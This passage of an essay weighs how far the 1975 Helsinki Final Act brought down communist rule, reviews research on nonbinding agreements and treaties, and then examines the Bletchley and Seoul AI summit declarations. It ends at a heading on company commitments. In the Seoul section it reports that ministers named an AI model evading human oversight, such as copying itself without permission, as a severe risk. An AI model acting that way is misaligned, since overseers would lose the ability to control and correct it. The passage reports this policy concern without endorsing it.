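If opposition based on the Final Act drove the collapse, governments that faced more of it should have fallen sooner or in a different way. The table below tests this and applies the same test to the leading economic explanation, debt to the West.

| Country | Helsinki-based opposition | Western debt by 1989 | What happened to communist rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland | Weak, but Solidarity once had about ten million members | Very high | Round-table talks and a partly free election; non-communist prime minister in August 1989 |
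| Hungary | Small circles of intellectuals, then new parties from 1987 | Very high | Party reformers negotiated free elections for spring 1990 |
| East Germany | No independent rights group until the mid-1980s, but many exit applicants | High | Mass departures and protests; the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November 1989 |
| Bulgaria | None until the late 1980s | High | Party colleagues removed Todor Zhivkov on 10 November 1989 |
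| Czechoslovakia | Charter 77, with about 1,900 signatories | Low | Mass protests in November 1989; Havel became president in December |
| Romania | Tiny | Almost none | Uprising in December 1989; officially 1,104 dead |
| Soviet Union | Helsinki groups in five republics, crushed by 1982 | Rising | Failed coup in August 1991; break-up in December |
| Albania (refused to take part in 1975) | None | None until 1990 | Student protests in December 1990; communists lost power in 1992 |
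| China (outside the CSCE) | None | Moderate | The army crushed protests in June 1989; the party stayed in power |

The strength of a country's Helsinki-based opposition does not predict when its regime fell. Bulgaria's Zhivkov, who had faced almost none, lost power a week before the start of the protests that brought down the Czechoslovak leadership, which had faced Charter 77 for almost thirteen years. The Soviet Union had the most Helsinki groups and outlasted all its European allies. The historian Ned Richardson-Little makes a similar point in *40 Years Later* (historyned.blog, 2015), noting that East Germany, Romania and Bulgaria lacked early rights groups. He calls the links between the Final Act, human-rights activism and 1989 "tenuous".

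But debt does not predict the timing either. Ceaușescu imposed severe austerity to pay off Romania's foreign loans and finished in the spring of 1989. Czechoslovakia owed comparatively little, and Albania's constitution prohibited foreign credit. Kotkin's account of a bankrupt establishment fits Poland, Hungary and East Germany much better than it fits these three countries.

The manner of the collapse varied more. Opposition movements won the first competitive elections in Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, but former communists won them in Romania, Bulgaria and Albania, where almost nobody had organised independently before the crisis. Thomas's theory predicts something like this, because a long-standing opposition can supply negotiators and candidates whom the public already knows.

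However, Czechoslovakia was the only country where that opposition came largely from people who had organised around international human-rights texts. Poland's Solidarity came out of the shipyards, and Hungary's transition owed much to reformers inside the party. East Germany does not fit the Helsinki explanation at all. Its dissidents led the protests of 1989, but in March 1990 voters chose allies of the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, and gave the dissidents' own alliance about 3 percent. openDemocracy describes the ideas that Czechoslovak dissidents developed from the 1975 agreements as crucial to communism's overthrow "across the continent". That may be right for Prague, but in an extract carried by Biblio, Kotkin uses the phrase "nonorganized mobilization" for most of the region, and it describes Bucharest and Leipzig better.

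Albania's communist regime fell without having signed the Final Act. According to Hamit Kaba, one of the historians in the collection that Pap reviews, its leaders stayed out of the CSCE on ideological grounds and because they believed that their hold on the country required isolation. They seem to have taken the danger of Basket III more seriously than Brezhnev did, and isolation may have kept them in power for an extra year. But Albanians were also watching every neighbouring regime fall, so if the Final Act had caused the other revolutions of 1989, it would have contributed indirectly to Albania's too.

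Mongolia, a Soviet dependency in Asia, is a cleaner case because it was outside the CSCE. Its communist leadership resigned in March 1990 after peaceful protests. Like the European allies, Mongolia had relied on Soviet money and troops.

Zubok uses China to challenge any explanation based on norms. Chinese leaders rejected the principles that Brezhnev and Gorbachev accepted, and they kept power. The survival of a government that never made the promise appears to fit Thomas's argument, but China's leaders were also willing to order troops to fire on large crowds and had no foreign patron who could withdraw support. Zubok suggests that Soviet leaders may have been open to the Helsinki principles because they thought of themselves as Europeans. If so, their attitude to the norms came partly from that identity, and the comparison with China does not show what the text itself did.

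### The covenant as a rival

The Soviet Union ratified the binding UN Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1973, two years before the Final Act. The covenant, which took effect in 1976, covers freedom of conscience, expression and assembly and the right to leave one's country. Richardson-Little, Dietz and Mark point out in *New Perspectives on Socialism and Human Rights in East Central Europe* that most of communist Europe had ratified it by the end of 1975. Britain did not ratify it until 1976, France until 1980 and the United States until 1992.

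East European leaders did not think they were conceding much in Principle VII, because they had already agreed to these rights elsewhere. East Germany's negotiators took the hardest line in the bloc, but Richardson-Little found that they did not object to human rights language as long as it referred to the UN covenants. The Politburo in East Berlin accepted this even for religious freedom. So if the norms alone had been enough to undermine communist rule, the covenants should have undermined it without the Final Act.

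North Korea joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1981, with no visible effect. States that join must report on their own conduct to a UN committee of experts. A separate protocol lets individuals complain to the committee, but the Soviet Union did not accept it until 1991. A Soviet citizen could cite the covenant to a local official but could not easily get a foreign government to respond.

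The Final Act filled this gap through its review meetings and by giving Western governments standing to complain whether or not they had ratified the covenants. It also put human rights into the same negotiations as borders, trade and military security, all of which mattered to Soviet leaders. A government that wrecked the CSCE could therefore lose a disarmament conference. The covenant offered Moscow no comparable bargain, and a government that ignored it lost little.

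In Principle VII of the Final Act, the signatories promised to fulfil their obligations under the covenants, so a Western delegate at Belgrade could raise a breach of the covenant as a breach of the Final Act. Charter 77 had also invoked both texts, so it is impossible to separate their effects in Czechoslovakia.

Nearly all of the norms Thomas emphasises were already available in other documents. The Final Act mostly added a recurring meeting, a set of governments entitled to complain, and a link to things that Soviet leaders wanted. A defender of Thomas could reply that norms acquire force through such procedures, and that he never claimed words could work without people to use them. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the content of the promise less important than his book's subtitle implies.

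Communist governments had also taught their citizens a socialist language of rights. By the 1960s, the official doctrine was that socialism protected human rights better than capitalism did. Richardson-Little and colleagues argue that dissidents adopted this language as well as borrowing from the West. In Bulgaria, the party had promised workers more social rights in return for higher productivity, and some workers turned to human-rights protest when it failed to deliver. In Poland in 1976, KOR's intellectuals avoided talking to workers about human rights and focused on workplace problems.

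The same home-grown language reached the party leadership. In the 1980s, officials across the bloc tried to draft a Socialist Declaration of Human Rights as propaganda, and reformers used the project to argue for democratisation. Gorbachev thus had a source for his views on rights that owed little to Basket III, although he also cited the Final Act.

### Debt, arms and the decision not to use force

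Eastern European governments borrowed heavily from the West in the 1970s. Kalinovsky says Moscow encouraged them to do so to modernise their industries, while Penguin's summary of *Uncivil Society* emphasises consumer goods. Their countries did not export enough to repay the loans, which came due in the early 1980s. "The GDR was a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank run," Kotkin writes. He means that East Germany paid its old creditors with money from new ones until its citizens lost confidence all at once.

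His comparison allows for a larger role for the Final Act than he intends. A bank run starts when people see others taking their money out, and the East German equivalent was leaving the country. People applying to leave had been quoting the Final Act to officials since the 1970s, and when Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans in September 1989, tens of thousands left within weeks. The Final Act had helped make leaving something an ordinary East German could ask for, though it did not cause the insolvency.

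Debt and human rights also reinforced each other. By 1988, Gorbachev had made clear that Eastern European governments could not count on Soviet troops or money. They had to turn to their Western creditors, and Kalinovsky writes that they could hope for leniency only if they considered Western concerns about human rights. The CSCE had helped keep those concerns on the agenda for thirteen years. If the creditors' leverage helped dissidents only when someone raised their cases, and raising their cases did little without that leverage, then assigning each cause a percentage makes no sense. This is the best argument for Niedhart's view that the Helsinki effect cannot be separated from other causes.

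The economic explanation has its own weaknesses when applied to the Soviet Union. Historians generally assume that poor economic performance forced Gorbachev to reform, but Kalinovsky noted in 2017 that archival research on the Soviet economy of the 1980s had barely begun. Economic decline made reform attractive, but it did not require Gorbachev to hold free elections or release prisoners, and China's leaders responded to their own economic problems very differently.

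Timing weakens Sempa's case for Reagan's arms build-up. American pressure peaked in the early 1980s, when Moscow cut emigration to almost nothing and arrested more dissidents. Military spending may have added to the strain that persuaded Soviet leaders to look for a way out. But James Graham Wilson, another historian whose work Kalinovsky reviews, finds that neither side had a master plan for ending the Cold War, and that Reagan had wanted to work with Moscow from early in his presidency. Domber rejects any claim that the United States was directly responsible for communism's collapse in Eastern Europe.

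The Soviet decision not to use force explains the timing best. Soviet troops had saved communist rule in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Once it was clear they would not intervene again, all six allied regimes fell in less than a year, whether or not they had debts or dissidents. Most of them could still have used their own police and soldiers, as China did, so Soviet restraint was not enough by itself to bring them down. But it is the one major change that affected all six just before they fell.

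The Final Act probably played a small part in that restraint. Morgan thinks it repudiated the Brezhnev Doctrine, under which Moscow had claimed the right to intervene when an ally strayed from socialism. Sempa follows the columnist James Burnham, who thought it strengthened the doctrine. The wording supports Morgan's reading, but Soviet leaders had already signed the Final Act when they pressed the Polish party to crush Solidarity in 1981. The difference in 1989 was the leader, who wanted Western credit, arms agreements and a partnership with Western Europe, and would have lost them all by invading Poland.

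Gorbachev's restraint was also less consistent inside the Soviet Union. Troops killed demonstrators in Tbilisi in 1989, Baku in 1990 and Vilnius in 1991, all after the Vienna meeting had approved his human-rights conference.

Nationalism did most to determine how the Soviet Union itself ended, because the republics left one after another. The Helsinki groups in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia had consisted mostly of national activists, so the Final Act deserves some credit for giving these movements a public platform in the 1970s. But by the late 1980s they had stronger arguments. In August 1989, as many as two million Estonians, Latvians and Lithuanians formed a human chain across their countries to mark the anniversary of the 1939 pact in which Hitler and Stalin had divided up Eastern Europe. The Final Act was a less obvious text for people who wanted to leave the state, because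 it gave assurances about existing frontiers.

### A history without the conference

If the Geneva talks had failed in 1974 and nobody had signed the Final Act, the Soviet human-rights movement would still have existed, as would the covenants, foreign radio, the debts, and the American trade restrictions on countries that limited emigration. Czech intellectuals would still have protested when police arrested the Plastic People of the Universe, though perhaps with fewer signatures. Morgan concedes that Gorbachev might still have followed much the same policies.

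Without the Final Act, Western governments would probably have complained about prisoners one country at a time, if at all, and the smaller ones would have had little reason to join in. There would probably have been no Vienna meeting at which Moscow had to make concessions to host a conference, and liberal Soviet diplomats like Kovalev and Adamishin would have lacked a negotiation through which to promote their views. Communist rule would most likely still have ended, with more of the dissidents spending longer in prison beforehand.

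Even that is uncertain. Blanton, in *The End of the Cold War*, warns against "retrospective determinism", the habit of treating what happened as the only thing that could have happened. The opening of the Berlin Wall is an example of an event that could have gone differently. A party spokesman, Günter Schabowski, mistakenly announced that the border was open immediately, and crowds went to the crossings. In Kalinovsky's retelling of the historian Mary Elise Sarotte's account, Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at Bornholmer Street, let the worst troublemakers through and stamped their papers so that they could not return. When he discovered that some of them had left sleeping children at home, he let those parents back in, and after breaking one order he saw little reason to keep obeying the others.

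If the timing depended on events like this, a small influence could have changed it, and the Final Act might have mattered a great deal in a way nobody recorded. But so might hundreds of other small influences. Contingency therefore makes Thomas's claim harder both to dismiss and to confirm.

The clearest evidence that the Final Act sped things up comes from the settlement after the collapse. The original CSCE negotiations took almost three years. In 1990 the same governments drafted the Charter of Paris within months, because they could reuse principles they had all accepted in 1975. John Maresca, who led the American delegation, recalled "broad agreement about the basic underlying concepts". Zubok adds that President George H. W. Bush turned the idea of collective European security into a US-led order. NATO kept most of the power, even though the settlement took much of its language from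 the CSCE.

### Which links survive

A chain of plausible steps can still be improbable as a whole. If each of five steps had a 70 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about 17 percent. These numbers are invented and Thomas's steps are not fully independent, but the arithmetic is a reason to judge each step separately.

The Final Act clearly led people to form monitoring groups that would not otherwise have taken the same shape. There is also good evidence that foreign sponsors used the groups' findings and won some real concessions.

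The claim that Soviet leaders could not renounce their Helsinki commitments has moderately strong support. They did stay in the CSCE, but the best-documented reason is that they wanted other things from it, and the embarrassment of leaving seems to have mattered less. The evidence that the Final Act influenced Soviet reformers is mixed. They certainly used it, and the Soviet bid to host the Moscow conference gave other governments leverage over Soviet policy. It is much less clear that the text changed what Gorbachev wanted to do.

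The argument is weakest in its last step, from these effects to the collapse. Communist governments also fell in Albania and Mongolia, which had not signed the Final Act in 1975, so it was not necessary for such a government to fall. It also explains little about why so many fell in the same few months. Thomas's claim that it contributed significantly holds up best in Czechoslovakia, where people who had spent years asking the government to keep its promises were ready to negotiate when its leaders lost confidence.

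## What other nonbinding commitments did over the decades

People still study the Final Act because communist rule in Europe ended soon afterwards. If the Soviet Union had lasted into the next century, the document would probably interest only a few specialists in détente. The Final Act is therefore a risky guide to other nonbinding commitments, because people mostly remember agreements that were followed by major events.

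An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose governments sign 400 nonbinding agreements, and 20 of them (5 percent) cause a major change decades later. In another 40 cases, the promised change happens for unrelated reasons. Historians write about most of the 60 agreements that seem to have worked and very few of the other 340.

| What followed the agreement | Agreements | Share that become famous | Famous agreements |
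| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agreement caused the change | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| The change came for other reasons | 40 | 80% | 32 |
| No major change | 340 | 5% | 17 |
| Total | 400 | | 65 |

The promised change followed 48 of the 65 famous agreements, so a reader who knows only those may conclude that such promises work about three-quarters of the time. Removing the coincidences leaves 16 out of 65, or 25 percent, which is still five times the true rate.

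Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) assembled more than 3,000 American examples for *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*. In a footnote, they cite the Helsinki Accords to show that ambitious nonbinding agreements are not new. They add that many people consider the accords an important cause of the Soviet Union's fall, citing an earlier essay by Daniel Thomas.

### Why governments choose this form

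Nobody had counted such agreements before, because the US government kept no central record of them. Bradley and his co-authors searched public archives, sent freedom-of-information requests to more than twenty agencies and sued three of them. They found over 800 joint statements and 2,400 more formal agreements, mostly since 1989. The collection is far from complete, since the Defense Department alone identified 6,000 documents that might qualify and had handed over only several hundred. Even so, by 2016 the nonbinding agreements in the collection were beginning to outnumber the binding ones that the State Department reported to Congress. Officials and scholars in most of the other countries surveyed had noticed the same trend.

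Most of the formal agreements cover routine matters. More than half concern cooperation between regulators, and about half provide for exchanging information. Canada and the United States, for example, agreed to work together against alcohol and tobacco smuggling. Such agreements largely enforce themselves, since either side can stop cooperating if the other does. Human-rights promises can't be enforced this way. France, for example, could not respond to the Soviet arrest of Yuri Orlov by arresting one of its own physicists. The thousands of technical agreements are therefore little evidence of how often a promise like the Final Act succeeds, and there is no comparable list of promises about how governments treat their own citizens.

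In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, the political scientist Charles Lipson (1991) calls informal agreements "the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied". Governments sign treaties to make their promises more credible, because a treaty stakes the nation's reputation on compliance. Informal agreements are more ambiguous, and governments choose them for that reason. They can also be quick and secret. The Cuban missile crisis ended in 1962 with informal promises. In one of them, the United States agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey, which it hid from the public for years.

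Domestic politics often matters as much as diplomacy when governments choose nonbinding agreements. When a congressional committee asked John Kerry, then secretary of state, why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, he replied that getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible". An official at the US environmental agency told Bradley and colleagues that the agency prefers nonbinding agreements because Congress might cut the money needed to carry agreements out. Antitrust officials use nonbinding agreements to build trust with countries they do not yet know well.

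Nonbinding commitments can also allow governments to promise more. A government that fears breaking a treaty has a reason to weaken the text before signing, but it may accept a stronger text that is not law. The 2015 Paris Agreement is a treaty, but its drafters wrote that countries "should", rather than "shall", meet their targets for cutting emissions. Nearly every country joined, whereas the earlier Kyoto Protocol had imposed binding targets on developed countries only.

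Guzman, a law professor, finds it puzzling that states choose weak forms of agreement when promises between states are already hard to make believable. A stronger form makes compliance more likely, but it also makes a violation more damaging to the violator's reputation, and that loss does not compensate the other side. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a promise is worth 100 to two states together if they keep it. As a declaration, it has a 60 percent chance of being kept, and a violator loses 10 in reputation, so the expected value is 60 − 4 = 56. As a treaty, it has a 75 percent chance, but a violator loses 80, so the expected value is 75 − 20 = 55. The declaration is slightly better even though the states are more likely to break it. If a treaty raised the chance of compliance to 90 percent, its expected value would be 90 − 8 = 82, and the states should sign one.

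A binding agreement is only one way for a government to stake its reputation. In *Raustiala on How International Law Works*, a review of Guzman's book, Raustiala (2008) compares binding law, as Guzman sees it, to special red paper that signals a very serious commitment. Governments can send the same signal in other ways, so the overall level of commitment may matter more than whether it is hard or soft law. Raustiala partly agrees with this view.

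By this measure the Final Act was an unusually strong commitment. Thirty-five leaders signed it in public, promised to publish it and set a date for reviewing it. Lipson says speed and discretion help make informal agreements attractive, but the Final Act had neither. An ordinary communiqué has the same legal status but puts much less of a government's reputation at risk, so it can probably achieve less than the Helsinki example suggests.

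### The statistics on human-rights treaties

The effects of nonbinding declarations are hard to test statistically because most states usually endorse them at the same time, which leaves few countries for comparison. Human-rights treaties are a useful substitute because countries join them in different years and, although the treaties are binding, courts and other governments rarely enforce them.

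Oona Hathaway's influential 2002 paper, *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared 166 countries over nearly four decades on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. After allowing for differences such as wealth, war and democracy, Hathaway found that countries that had ratified a treaty generally behaved no better than those that had not, and in some comparisons behaved worse. Full democracies were a partial exception. She suggested that the praise governments win for ratifying can relieve the pressure on them to change.

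Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui reached a similar result in 2005, using data on 153 countries from 1976 to 1999. Governments that had ratified more human-rights treaties were no less repressive, and some were more so. But countries whose citizens belonged to more international organisations tended to have better records, although countries that let people join such organisations were probably less repressive to begin with. They called this pattern a paradox of empty promises. A government may sign a treaty for show, but its promise adds to the legitimacy of human rights, which activists and their allies abroad can then use against it, as in the boomerang pattern. This resembles what happened after Helsinki.

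In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons argued that a treaty can put an issue on the national agenda, give citizens grounds to sue, and encourage them to organise. But people need both a reason to act and a realistic chance of success. They have less reason in stable democracies, where most rights are already secure, and protest is usually too dangerous in stable dictatorships. She therefore expected treaties to help most in countries between the two, or moving from one to the other.

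Her results broadly fit this prediction. Ratifying the convention against torture, for instance, was associated with less torture in countries with some experience of democracy, but not in stable autocracies. Governments that already plan to improve may be more likely to ratify, so to help account for this, Simmons also used factors that affect ratification, such as how hard a country's constitution makes it to ratify a treaty. This approach assumes that those factors have no other connection with torture.

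The Soviet Union of 1975 was a stable dictatorship, where Simmons's theory predicts little improvement. It began to resemble her middle group only under Gorbachev, when the government released prisoners and citizens could use old promises more safely. On this account, the Helsinki commitments took a long time to have an effect because political conditions had to change first, and a promise made in a country where conditions never change might never have one.

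All these studies depend on scores that researchers derive from reports by organisations such as Amnesty International and the US State Department. Christopher Fariss pointed out in 2014 that these organisations have become stricter. They have better information than they had in the 1970s, look in more places and count more kinds of police violence as abuse. A country could therefore get a worse score in 1999 than in 1979 for the same conduct. Because more countries had ratified treaties by 1999, the treaties could appear to make abuse worse.

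Fariss corrected for this with a statistical model that lets the standard used in the annual reports change over time. He anchored the model with records of mass killings and other extreme repression, which researchers compiled after the events and could revise as new evidence appeared. In the corrected scores, respect for human rights had improved since the late 1970s, and ratifying the torture convention was associated with better behaviour instead of worse.

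David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov disputed his correction in 2018, arguing that the model gives too much weight to mass killings. They got the same upward trend when they replaced the data on torture, political imprisonment and other lesser abuses with random numbers. The trend disappeared when they gave every kind of abuse about equal weight. Fariss is surely right that standards of reporting can change, but the size of the change is uncertain. His work weakens the claim that treaties do harm, but it does not establish that they do much good.

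### What the public thinks of a broken pledge

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can randomly choose who hears about a promise. For *International commitments and domestic opinion* (2019), Tingley and Tomz asked 2,230 American adults in late 2018 to imagine the year 2021. Some read that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut carbon emissions by 25 percent, and others read that it had refused to join. Everyone then chose between policies that households would have to pay for.

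When the choice was between doing nothing and a 25 percent cut costing the average household $32 a month, a pledge raised support for the cut from 64 to 78 percent. The effect was larger when the alternative was a 10 percent cut costing $10 a month, with support for the 25 percent cut rising from 36 to 65 percent. The pledge also worked across party lines, raising Republican support for the 25 percent cut over inaction from 46 to 66 percent. Respondents either read that the agreement carried no penalties or saw no mention of penalties.

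The size of the promise mattered too. When the government had pledged a cut of only 10 percent, support for a 25 percent cut over a 10 percent one fell to 28 percent, eight points lower than with no pledge, because the small pledge had made the smaller cut more acceptable. A 30 percent pledge also worked less well than a 25 percent one, because both policies on offer would break it. This is some evidence against the common view that a weak first promise does no harm and can always be strengthened later.

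A companion study, *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements* (2022), examined the effect of foreign criticism. Tingley and Tomz told 2,884 people that the United States had pledged a 25 percent cut, then gave them different accounts of what the country did next. Half also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

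| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Foreign criticism hurt the government mainly when it had kept only part of its promise. Without criticism, fully keeping the promise would earn the government only nine points more approval than making the small cut. If foreigners criticised it only when it fell short, the difference would be about thirty points. Apologising and promising to do better reduced the damage from 22 points to 8, while telling foreigners not to meddle did little to reduce it. Criticism from allies was no more effective than criticism from other countries.

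These experiments measure what people would think if they knew about the promise and the breach. The researchers told respondents which policies would violate the pledge. In the Soviet Union, people went to prison for collecting that kind of information. The first study also compared making a pledge with openly refusing to make one, so some of the difference may come from the refusal. President Donald Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026. Any political damage from public disapproval was not enough to prevent either withdrawal.

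Soviet leaders did not face competitive elections, so they had much less to fear from an unfavourable survey. The research described in UC San Diego's release *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act on climate* (2023) has a similar limitation. It found that shaming can be an effective incentive for many countries under the Paris Agreement, but it also examined the role of political institutions and public concern, which vary greatly between countries. Public opinion may explain why a democracy keeps a nonbinding promise, but not much of what Moscow did before Gorbachev.

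### Human rights, privacy and cyberattacks

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the OECD's privacy guidelines, both nonbinding, are old enough for their effects to be traced. They are well known partly because governments later turned much of their content into law, so they have the same selection problem as Helsinki. They are more useful for seeing how nonbinding commitments can become law than for judging how often that happens.

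The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none. The Soviet Union and five other communist states abstained, as did Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Eleanor Roosevelt, who had chaired the drafting, told the Assembly that the text was not a treaty and imposed no legal obligation. The Commission on Human Rights had already decided that it had no power to act on individual complaints, and held to this position for about twenty years.

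Legal drafters used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights more readily. The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 cites it in the preamble and turns many of its civil rights into binding law, which a court in Strasbourg now enforces. Many new states borrowed from the Declaration for their constitutions. The United Nations took eighteen years to write the two covenants that put its contents into treaty form, and it took another ten for enough countries to ratify them. In 1980 an American appeals court cited the Declaration when it held that official torture violates international law, allowing a Paraguayan family to sue a police officer in New York. But in 2004 the US Supreme Court said that the Declaration does not by itself impose legal obligations.

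The Universal Declaration of Human Rights had its influence mostly through other texts, including Principle VII of the Final Act. Later drafters could start from a list of rights that most governments had already accepted, so they didn't have to argue about each one again. The Declaration did little for people whose governments refused to adopt the later texts or ignored them. South Africa, for example, abstained from the 1948 vote on the Declaration and kept apartheid for more than four decades afterward.

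Privacy law developed faster and more quietly. In September 1980 the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, recommended eight principles for handling personal data. For example, organisations should limit what they collect, say what it is for, keep it secure and let people see and correct their records. Several European countries already had privacy laws, and American officials suspected these would be used to keep out foreign computer companies. The guidelines offered both sides a common minimum standard so that data could keep crossing borders.

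Some later laws cite the guidelines. Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 refers to them in its preamble, and the stated purpose of New Zealand's 1993 act is to promote privacy in general accordance with them. The guidelines deserve less credit in Europe, because national laws came first and the Council of Europe opened a binding data-protection convention for signature just four months after the guidelines. Still, principles similar to most of the guidelines' eight appear in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018 and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

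These principles spread without anyone having to go to prison for them. Companies wanted to move data between countries, and from 1995 European law restricted transfers to places without adequate protection, which gave other governments a commercial reason to legislate. The guidelines were a good template for governments that wanted a law, but they had much less effect on the United States, which did not want one. It had supported the guidelines, yet forty years later it still had no general privacy law for private companies.

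The record on cyberattacks is poorer. In 2015 experts from twenty governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace in peacetime. One was that states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure. On 23 December the UN General Assembly called on all member states to be guided by the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

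All UN members, including Russia, endorsed the UN cyber norms again by consensus in 2021. The following February, an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled thousands of satellite modems there and elsewhere in Europe. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia. Western governments now sometimes cite the norms when they accuse another state, so the norms give them a basis for complaint, as the Final Act did at Belgrade. There is little sign so far that these complaints have deterred the accused states.

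Eleven years may be too short a test. Eleven years after the Final Act, Soviet labour camps still held political prisoners, and Jewish emigration was close to its lowest point. But the cyber norms also lack some of what made the Final Act useful. When a government refused an exit visa, there was a document and an applicant who could describe what happened. Cyberattacks are secret by design, the evidence often belongs to intelligence agencies or security companies, and the accused government can deny responsibility. The governments that would have to press for compliance also conduct their own cyber operations, which gives them a reason to keep the norms vague. In July 2025 UN members agreed to set up a permanent forum on the subject. Its meetings would at least provide regular occasions for complaints, though the forum will also work by consensus.

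### The Final Act after 1990

The Final Act itself has had a mixed record since the Cold War. In 1990 the CSCE states promised free elections and agreed to admit observers. In November 2004, observers from the OSCE, the CSCE's successor, reported that Ukraine's fraudulent presidential run-off did not meet these standards. Large crowds were already protesting in Kyiv. The supreme court annulled the result, and the opposition candidate won the repeat vote. The court ruled on Ukrainian law and evidence, but the observers made it harder for foreign governments to recognise the original winner.

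The promises failed completely in Yugoslavia, one of the original signatories. War began in Bosnia in April 1992 and killed about 100,000 people. The CSCE had just changed its rules to let the other states act without the offender's consent in cases of gross violations. In July they suspended Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro. They also sent observers to Kosovo and two other tense regions. Belgrade refused to let the observers stay beyond the summer of 1993 while the suspension continued, so punishing the government reduced the CSCE's access to the people it wanted to protect.

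In February 1993, three lawyers working under a CSCE procedure proposed a war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Three months later, the UN Security Council created one with binding powers. This helped bring some perpetrators to trial, but it did not stop the killing. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica. NATO air strikes and a ground offensive by Croatian and Bosnian troops did much more than any declaration to bring about the peace agreement that November.

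Russia's war in Ukraine is an even plainer breach of the Final Act. At a CSCE summit in Budapest in December 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had left on its territory. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirmed their commitment, in accordance with the Final Act, to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in February 2022. Russia also violated the UN Charter and its 1997 friendship treaty with Ukraine, both binding, so it would probably have broken the Helsinki promise even if that had been binding too.

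The OSCE had kept unarmed monitors in Ukraine since 2014. Their mandate needed the consent of every participating state, and when Russia withheld it in March 2022, the mission had to close. Russian-backed authorities in eastern Ukraine imprisoned several of the mission's local employees. 45 states were still able to send legal experts to investigate, because they used a procedure from the 1991 Moscow conference that can be started without consensus. In April 2022 the experts reported clear patterns of violations of the laws of war by Russian forces. The procedure could produce an accurate public record without Russia's consent, but it could not change Russia's conduct.

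Ludmila Alexeyeva, who had returned to Russia from exile, led the revived Moscow Helsinki Group from 1996 until her death in 2018. Vladimir Putin visited her at home on her ninetieth birthday. On 25 January 2023, a Moscow court dissolved the group at the request of the justice ministry, which complained that the group was registered in Moscow but had been active in other regions. The original group had also worked far beyond Moscow, and the KGB had used labour camps to stop it.

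Western governments and the OSCE's human-rights office protested. But the West had already imposed heavy sanctions over the war, and Putin, unlike Brezhnev and Gorbachev, was not seeking Western approval for a conference or an arms treaty. Russia remained in the OSCE, where other governments could still read out its Helsinki commitments to its representatives.

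## What the AI summit declarations promise

Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 for the first international summit on AI safety. Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Each produced at least one joint statement, none of which is a treaty. Soviet dissidents could use the Final Act because it named acts they could check, promised what individuals would be allowed to do, committed governments to publish the text, and set a date for them to review each other's records. Moscow also wanted other things from the process. The AI statements can be examined for the same features.

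### Bletchley

The United States and China both signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Getting both to sign was an achievement, since the United States had tightened its limits on chip sales to China only two weeks earlier. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The governments agreed that the most capable general-purpose models, which they called frontier AI, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. They were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed that developers of these models have a particularly strong responsibility for making them safe.

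The governments' promises are much weaker than their warnings. They resolve to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to support an international research network. Each country will develop its own policies, which might differ according to national circumstances. The governments "encourage" companies to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. A government that passed no laws and tested no models would not clearly be breaking any of these promises. The only date in the text is in the last sentence, where the governments look forward to meeting again in 2024.

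A smaller group, which did not include China, went a little further on the second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and ten companies recognised the importance of working together on testing.

### Seoul

The Seoul summit produced separate texts for leaders, ministers and companies. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces the government texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration and an annex on safety research. They intended to share information about models, monitor safety incidents and "report progress", but did not specify to whom or when. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day, but China signed none of the texts.

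The ministers made the most specific government promises in any of the summit texts. They recognised that a model would pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission. They accepted a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluations of potentially dangerous models developed in their own countries. They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

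The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers had signed something looser, an ambition to develop proposals, which a government can have without ever producing any. But the promise had a definite subject and a deadline, so anyone could have asked in Paris what had become of it. The Paris statement does not mention thresholds.

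### What the companies promised

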